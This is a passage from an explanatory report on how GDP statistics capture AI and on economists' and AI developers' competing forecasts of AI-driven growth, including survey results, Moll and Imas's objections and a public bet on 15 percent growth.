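| Zhu, hedonic index | 40% | 300% |
| Korinek and McKelvey, users' requests | 94% | about 3,800% |

Differences in the years and models studied explain only part of the gap. Korinek and McKelvey track the lowest price for a given result, which falls faster than the price a typical buyer pays. Bontadini and colleagues probably understate the decline. On the scale they use, GPT-5 scores 150 and the much weaker Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 130, so dividing by the score makes GPT-5 only 15 percent better. The scale's designers could have given the same two models different scores, which would have changed that percentage.

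Most AI services are intermediate goods, so even a perfect price index for AI would not make growth of 2,000 percent appear in GDP. A better model adds to real GDP when the firm that uses it produces more, or charges less for the same thing. There are early signs of lower prices. *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) finds that American industries that use AI more intensively charge their customers less.

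Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all the quality gains had passed straight into final products, American growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. They call this an upper bound, and the true figure is probably far lower. Conversable Economist argues that users may value extra speed and power less and less once a tool is good enough for their task. Someone who wants to rewrite an email, for example, would not find a model 20 times as valuable just because it can prove a difficult theorem.

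In 2023 dollars, AI GDP in 2025 is $31 trillion, roughly the size of the whole American economy, but nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices. The figure is a useful measure of how fast AI capacity is growing, and it belongs in a separate account. Real GDP should directly include quality gains only for AI that consumers buy for themselves, for AI exports, and for new models that count as investment.

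### Is real GDP a quantity?

Better data could in principle fix all of these gaps. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that real GDP would still have a deeper problem, because it does not measure an amount of anything. Real growth is an average of the growth rates of different goods, weighted by spending shares that keep changing. The yearly averages add up to a consistent total only if everyone has the same unchanging tastes and divides spending between goods in the same proportions at every income. People don't meet these conditions. For example, someone close to starving spends most of their income on food, while a billionaire spends almost none.

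In one of his examples, an economy produces only food, and the quantity grows by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and performances grow by 1 percent a year. People are better off because they have music as well as the same amount of food. But measured growth falls, since it is now an average of 5 and 1 percent. If quartets took half of all spending for 20 years, real GDP would grow about 1.8-fold instead of 2.7-fold. If the musicians then stopped performing, the economy would produce exactly as much food as one that never had music, but its recorded GDP would be at least a third lower.

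The order of inventions matters for the same reason. In the Epoch AI interview, Trammell asked listeners to imagine two versions of the United States that are identical in 1950 and again in 2025. In one, the iPhone appears in 1971 and the microwave oven in 2006. Total measured growth differs between the two versions because the same goods have different shares of spending when they grow fast. He says total measured growth could be any number at all, given a suitable history in between.

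His interviewer, Anson Ho, replied that physicists are used to quantities that depend on the route taken, such as the work done in moving an object. That is a fair defence of the word "quantity", but it doesn't solve the practical problem that two economies producing exactly the same things can have different levels of real GDP.

The problem is small over a few years, when spending shares change little, but it could be severe in an economy that AI transforms within a decade or two. Trammell describes a model in which every good in turn becomes free and unlimited, yet real GDP growth never changes, because people always move their spending to newer goods that are still scarce. Books already work a little like this, since anyone can read the *Canterbury Tales* for free, so readers spend their money on new books. Full automation could therefore bring enormous progress without a matching rise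 in GDP growth, although Trammell also considers explosive GDP growth entirely possible.

Trammell accepts that GDP is a good guide to which countries are richer today, and to whether a country is richer than it was a century ago. He doubts that it is a good guide for comparing possible futures, because the one with slower measured growth may be the better place to live. Index-number specialists have known about the underlying mathematics since at least the 1970s, but how much it matters in practice is still an open question. Trammell illustrates its effect with invented economies and doesn't measure it for a real one.

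### How much could the statistics hide?

When productivity growth slowed in the mid-2000s, some economists suspected that GDP was missing the benefits of the internet. David Byrne and colleagues in 2016, and Syverson in 2017, concluded that the measurement errors were real but too small to explain the slowdown. The errors also didn't match the slowdown's pattern across countries. According to Riley, better price indexes for telecommunications and other improved methods reduced Britain's slowdown by a quarter of a percentage point.

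A constant error also can't hide a change in growth. If statisticians missed one point of growth every year, a rise from 3 to 10 percent would appear as a rise from 2 to 9. But the error may not have been constant. The Sears study finds the largest gap before the Second World War, which would reverse the usual view that consumption of goods grew faster after 1945. Costa (2001) finds that official figures understated growth in true income in the 1920s, 1930s and 1970s.

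Korinek and McKelvey accept that errors in measuring AI are too small to matter much for GDP today, but think they could become larger than the earlier errors over better chips and free websites, because people needed time to benefit from those, whereas AI could do the work itself. This is plausible, but it applies mainly to the value of what AI produces. If AI ran factories and sold their output, ordinary price and sales data would record much of the gain.

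The rough figures above for goods, free services and work at home add up to about one percentage point of growth a year, excluding health. Errors of that size could hide the whole effect of a moderately useful technology, but they could not make growth of 30 percent look like 3 percent. A fall in the spending share of whatever AI makes abundant could do that, as in the factory example, and better price indexes would not change that.

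### Separate accounts for AI

Korinek and McKelvey propose recording AI in a satellite account, a set of extra tables that uses the same concepts as GDP but leaves the headline figure unchanged. The account could include spending on AI computing, the capacity of the chips in use, and output adjusted for quality. They estimate output from computing instead of sales, so free use of AI would count too.

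Brookings proposes a quicker measure, an index of how much AI each industry and region uses. AI companies already count the tokens their models process, and could report totals without naming customers. Officials could then see whether productivity was rising fastest where AI use was rising fastest. Token counts can exaggerate growth in output, though, because the index would double if answers became twice as long but no more useful.

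Other proposals address particular gaps. Surveys of how people spend their time could ask about AI use at home. In *Estimating the Impact of “Free” AI Services on Growth and Productivity*, the Bureau of Economic Analysis describes one way to include free services, by estimating a value for free digital content and adding it to both output and productivity.

Quality adjustment will be the hardest part for statistical agencies to adopt. The index of capabilities that Bontadini and colleagues use belongs to a private research group, and agencies would have to agree on who maintains such a measure and how often it changes. The choice of benchmarks is another difficulty, because when Zhu removed a few suspect ones, the measured fall in prices changed a great deal even though the ranking of models barely changed. Measures of spending, chip capacity and electricity use don't depend on benchmarks,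 so agencies could publish those first. Counting research as investment, the last comparable reform, took decades from proposal to adoption, while American AI computing capacity has been tripling every year.

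## How fast do economists and AI developers expect growth to be?

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth range from less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to a doubling of output every year. The forecasts differ partly because they assume different kinds of AI and cover different periods. But people who expect the same AI also disagree, mainly over how quickly firms would use it and how much it would affect the economy.

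### One formula, two results

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI would add to total factor productivity over ten years, and so did Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Both papers multiply the same four numbers:

productivity gain = share of GDP from tasks AI can affect × share of those tasks worth automating × cost saving × labour's share of the value

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the inputs.

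| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Acemoglu estimates that AI will add 0.07 percentage points to annual growth, while Aghion and Bunel estimate 0.68. Aghion and Bunel's first three inputs are 3, 2.2 and 1.5 times as large as Acemoglu's, and multiplying these ratios gives roughly the tenfold gap between the two estimates.

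Both results are now mainly of historical interest because their inputs describe early AI systems. For example, Aghion and Bunel's count of affected tasks comes from a study of what GPT-4, a model from 2023, could do. In *Ignore the doomsayers*, Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel call their estimate a lower bound because it leaves out AI that produces new ideas, but they add that it ignores obstacles such as weak competition among AI companies.

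Even if AI could do every task at no cost, Aghion and Bunel's version of the formula would give a gain of at most 57 percent, or 4.6 percent a year for ten years. The formula is an approximation for small changes and leaves out growth in the capital stock, so it can't describe an economy that can add workers by building them.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, has made a newer estimate from the time people spend on tasks they bring to Claude. He says current models, used as they are now, could add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over the next decade, according to 赵's *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来* (2026), a Chinese report of a talk McCrory gave in September. That is close to the 1.5 points that Goldman Sachs expected from widespread adoption, as quoted in *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a compendium by the economist Tom Cunningham. Even without further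 progress in AI, McCrory's figure would roughly double the 1.7 percent growth that the Congressional Budget Office expects in the long run.

### The Chicago Fed survey

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed five groups about American growth (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*). The groups were 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and most experts earned $100 an hour.

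Respondents gave a general forecast, then separate ones for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks while matching them on cost and reliability, and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance on average. The table shows median forecasts of yearly GDP growth, with the two groups of AI experts combined.

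| | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The general forecasts are only slightly above the 2 percent that government agencies and private forecasters typically expect over the medium term. More surprisingly, economists expect growth of just 3.5 percent a year under rapid progress, some 15 years after machines overtake people at most work. They typically put the top of the plausible range at 7 percent.

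The survey may miss expectations of faster growth. It covers only two five-year periods, so a boom that began in 2031 and ended by 2044 would not appear. The medians also don't show the few respondents who expect growth well above 10 percent. Only about 3 percent of the experts the researchers contacted completed the survey, although weighting the economists' answers to correct for this made little difference.

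Karger and colleagues find that experts differ mostly over what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less over how soon it will arrive. Cunningham had argued the opposite. In line with Karger and colleagues' finding, Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that technologists and economists start from different beliefs about the world and may not differ much about AI.

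Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Korinek and colleagues asked American adults what they expected AI to do, then put the answers into their own model. The median answers implied that AI would make GDP 8 percent higher by 2030, far more than the public's direct forecasts of growth suggest.

### What AI developers expect

The best-known forecasts from AI companies are much higher. Moll and Imas collect several. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could raise growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the coming decade could bring growth of 30 percent a year or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for the economy doubling in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100 percent a year.

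Others in the industry expect slower growth. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has suggested about 5 percent, according to *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND. The AI experts in the Chicago Fed survey, about half of them employees of AI companies, also gave forecasts far below Amodei's. Executives who make bold predictions attract more attention than employees who don't, and they have a financial interest in high expectations. They also see new models before anyone else, which helps them forecast what AI will be able to do, but they learn little from this about hospitals or building sites.

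Sytsma's own model compares AI that only assists people with AI that can replace them entirely, in both research and production. Replacement raises average growth to 4 to 6 percent a year between 2025 and 2045. The gap between the two cases averages 3.8 percentage points, above the median of 2.6, because a few extreme simulations pull the average up. In simulations where AI agents make up at least 90 percent of the research workforce, the gap reaches 25 points or more by 2045.

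| Forecast | Made in | Period | AI assumed | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2024 | Ten years | Early systems, used for about 5% of work | 0.07 points extra |
| Aghion and Bunel | 2024 | Ten years | Early systems, used for 30% of work | 0.68 points extra |
| McCrory | September 2026 | Ten years | Current models, used as they are now | 1.8 points extra |
| Economists in Karger and colleagues | March 2026 | 2025–2029 | Whatever each respondent expects | 2.5% |
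| The same economists | March 2026 | 2045–2049 | Better than people at most tasks by 2030 | 3.5% |
| Sytsma | 2025 | 2025–2045 | Can replace all workers | 4–6% |
| Moll and Imas | September 2026 | 10 to 15 years | Continued explosive progress | 4–5% |
| Amodei | February 2026 | Not specified | Advanced AI | 10–15% |
| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | About a decade | AI far beyond human ability | 30% or more |

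The first three rows show extra productivity growth and the others show total GDP growth, so under Acemoglu's forecast the economy would still grow at about 2 percent. Sytsma's figures come from scenarios in which AI is safe and widely deployed. Moll and Imas offer theirs as a reasonable baseline, not a precise forecast.

### The case against double-digit growth

Moll and Imas expect AI's capabilities to keep rising explosively, and they make no claim about 2080 or 2100. Their argument concerns the next 10 to 15 years. They list five assumptions that all have to hold for growth to reach double digits:

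1. Automation is fast and spreads across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on whatever gets automated, instead of moving their money to bottleneck tasks or scarce materials.
3. Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

The list is useful but too strict. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent in the final year while faster research adds almost nothing, so a short burst of rapid growth doesn't require the fifth assumption. That assumption matters more for keeping growth that high. The fourth assumption also looks less important than the others. An attack that shut down a tenth of the economy for a month would reduce that year's output by less than 1 percent, although repeated attacks could make firms reluctant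 to rely on AI.

A list of necessary conditions can also make an outcome seem less likely than it is. Five unrelated conditions with a 70 percent chance each would have a 17 percent chance of all being met. The chance would be higher for these five, because AI good enough to automate research would also help firms automate everything else. Moll and Imas assign no probabilities, so their conclusion that double-digit growth is "extremely unlikely" depends on how doubtful each assumption is. Models of production already cover the second and fifth conditions, so the list mainly adds adoption and demand.

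### How quickly would firms use AI?

The Richmond Fed cites a Stanford figure that 78 percent of businesses used AI in 2024, up from 55 percent a year earlier, which was faster than the spread of personal computers or the internet at the same stage. But Clark Center's *AI and Growth* reports that most companies are still experimenting or running pilots, and that only about a third have begun to expand their AI programmes.

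Firms are slow to adopt AI partly because even a capable model needs access to their information. McCrory says large companies must first reorganise their data, which internal barriers often keep apart. Other delays come from outside the firm. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) uses medical imaging as an example. A hospital that wants AI to read scans has to satisfy device regulators, insurers and licensing boards, and American courts have not yet settled who is liable when the software misses a tumour. Health care accounts for about 18 percent of American GDP, so a delay there would noticeably affect the total.

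According to Shenk, electrification took about 40 years and computerisation about 20. The table shows how much growth AI would add each year if it eventually multiplied output by a given amount, with the gain spread evenly over time.

| Eventual gain in output | Over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7.2% | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| 3 times | 11.6% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| 10 times | 26% | 12% | 5.9% |

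Slow adoption rules out double-digit growth only if AI's eventual effect on output is fairly small. If AI spread at the speed of computerisation and eventually doubled output, it would add 3.5 percentage points a year to growth. Together with ordinary growth, that is slightly more than Moll and Imas's baseline. A tenfold increase in output at the same speed would mean double-digit growth.

AI could also spread faster than earlier technologies because it can do some of the work of adoption, such as connecting software and preparing regulatory applications. New firms built around AI could take customers from those that reorganise slowly. This seems most likely in software and professional services, where a competitor needs little equipment and few permits. New firms would speed adoption less in medicine, schooling or electricity supply. Acemoglu told a Clark Center panel that useful applications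 take time to perfect and then more time to adopt "in complex organizations", and faster models don't remove the second delay.

According to *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025), the extra growth would also fade once adoption was complete, unless AI led to further inventions, as the electric dynamo did, or improved research, as the microscope did.

### Who would buy the output?

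If machines replaced most workers, those workers would lose the wages they now spend. Imas examines this objection in a separate essay, *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, which begins with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. Once machines do all the fishing and picking, the workers earn nothing, and the owners buy only 200 items a day, although the machines could supply 10,000.

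The essay turns this into a simple model in which output equals whatever people choose to buy:

output = spending that doesn't depend on income ÷ (1 − share of income people spend)

At first, workers receive 60 percent of income and spend 90 percent of what they earn. Owners receive the rest and spend 20 percent of it, so together they spend 62 percent of all income. Spending that doesn't depend on income is 38, so output is 38 ÷ (1 − 0.62), or 100. AI then cuts workers' share of income to 5 percent. Workers and owners now spend only 23.5 percent of all income, and lower prices raise the other spending only slightly, to 40. Output falls to 40 ÷ (1 − 0.235), or about 52.

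This version's greatest weakness is that it leaves out investment. Owners can buy new machines with money they don't spend on themselves. In an extended version, firms start by investing 15 percent of output and would have to raise that share to more than half to prevent a slump. The essay calls such an increase unrealistic unless profitable projects become far more common.

Growth of 10 percent a year at today's capital-output ratio would require investing 52.5 percent of output. The saving that causes a slump in the essay's model is about that large. For some years, firms could sell mostly to each other, with steelmakers buying robots and robot makers buying steel. This would depend on firms expecting to find customers eventually. If each waited for the others to expand, demand could fall short even though the economy could produce far more.

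Imas concludes that output probably wouldn't shrink. For that to happen, labour's share of income would have to collapse, and it falls only to 45 percent even in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues. Rich people have also kept finding new things to buy, such as air conditioning and foreign travel. In the example, output would stay at 100 if new goods doubled the spending that doesn't depend on income. Governments could also share out capital income, for example through a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend. Imas still thinks weak demand could keep growth near the low end of current forecasts.

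Even without a slump, growth could be limited if people in rich countries do not want many times more than they have. Noahpinion's *Roundup #80* suggests this as one reason why no group in the Chicago Fed survey expects a take-off. This is hard to rule out, but people who wanted few extra goods could still pay for better health or longer lives.

An economy could also save too little, rather than too much as on the island. In *Robots Are Us*, a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues that the essay describes, automation lowers young people's wages, so they save less and the capital stock shrinks over several generations. Giving workers part ownership of capital would help in both cases.

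### A bet on 15 percent

In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet $60,000 on fast growth, against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the original terms.

The fast-growth side wins the bet if real American GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Using the earlier peak excludes rebounds from recessions. If GDP per person fell from 100 to 85 and returned to 100 a year later, it would have grown by 17.6 percent, but this would not settle the bet. The population count includes only humans, even if official statistics one day add AI systems.

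The bet had grown by November, and Moll now stands to lose $80,000 or win $20,000, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has joined the fast-growth side. Robin Hanson is betting against fast growth, although machines raise growth to 45 percent a year in his 2001 model.

At odds of four to one, the bet favours the fast-growth side if the true probability of fast growth is above 20 percent, and Moll's side if it is below. The 20 percent therefore lies between the two sides' estimates, and neither side has to believe it. The odds are also an imperfect measure of belief because money would matter less to most people if the world became rich enough for the fast-growth side to win. MacAskill partly avoids this problem by having any winnings go to charity.

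Moll could win the bet even if AI had a large effect. If output per person grew by 10 percent a year from 2028 to 2033, it would rise by 77 percent in total, and MacAskill would still lose.

### Do good AI forecasts carry over to GDP?

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94 percent by September.

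This record is a good reason to expect capable AI sooner than economists and superforecasters do, but it has much less effect on growth forecasts. If the economists in the Chicago Fed survey became certain of rapid AI progress, their median forecast of annual growth for 2025 to 2029 would rise only from 2.5 to 3.3 percent. Todd's scores can't show whether these economists are right about how such progress would affect growth, because no forecaster has seen an economy with AI that capable.

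AI revenue is more closely related to GDP than test scores are, but it is still small. In Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, the analyst Azeem Azhar estimates that it had reached an annual rate of about $175 billion in June 2026 and was growing about three times as fast as revenue in earlier internet booms. Even if all the customers were American, that would be only about half a percent of US GDP, and much of it is a cost to the firms that pay it.

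Suppose every dollar of AI revenue came with two dollars of extra output, and revenue doubled every year. AI would add about 1 percentage point to growth in the first year, 2 in the second, 4 in the third and almost 9 in the fourth. A forecaster who expected the doubling to continue would predict double-digit growth, while one who agreed about almost all of the revenue so far but expected the doubling to stop after two years would predict growth close to the Chicago Fed medians.

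The GDP data so far fit both views. Haver Analytics' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put American growth in the first half of 2026 at 1.75 percent a year, even though business spending on technology was growing at double-digit rates. Growth jumped to 4.3 percent in the third quarter, but one quarter is too short to establish a trend. Economists who expected AI to have little effect on GDP have been about right so far, though they often underestimated AI's capabilities. Most of the developers' growth forecasts are for the 2030s, so the developers don't have a comparable track record yet.
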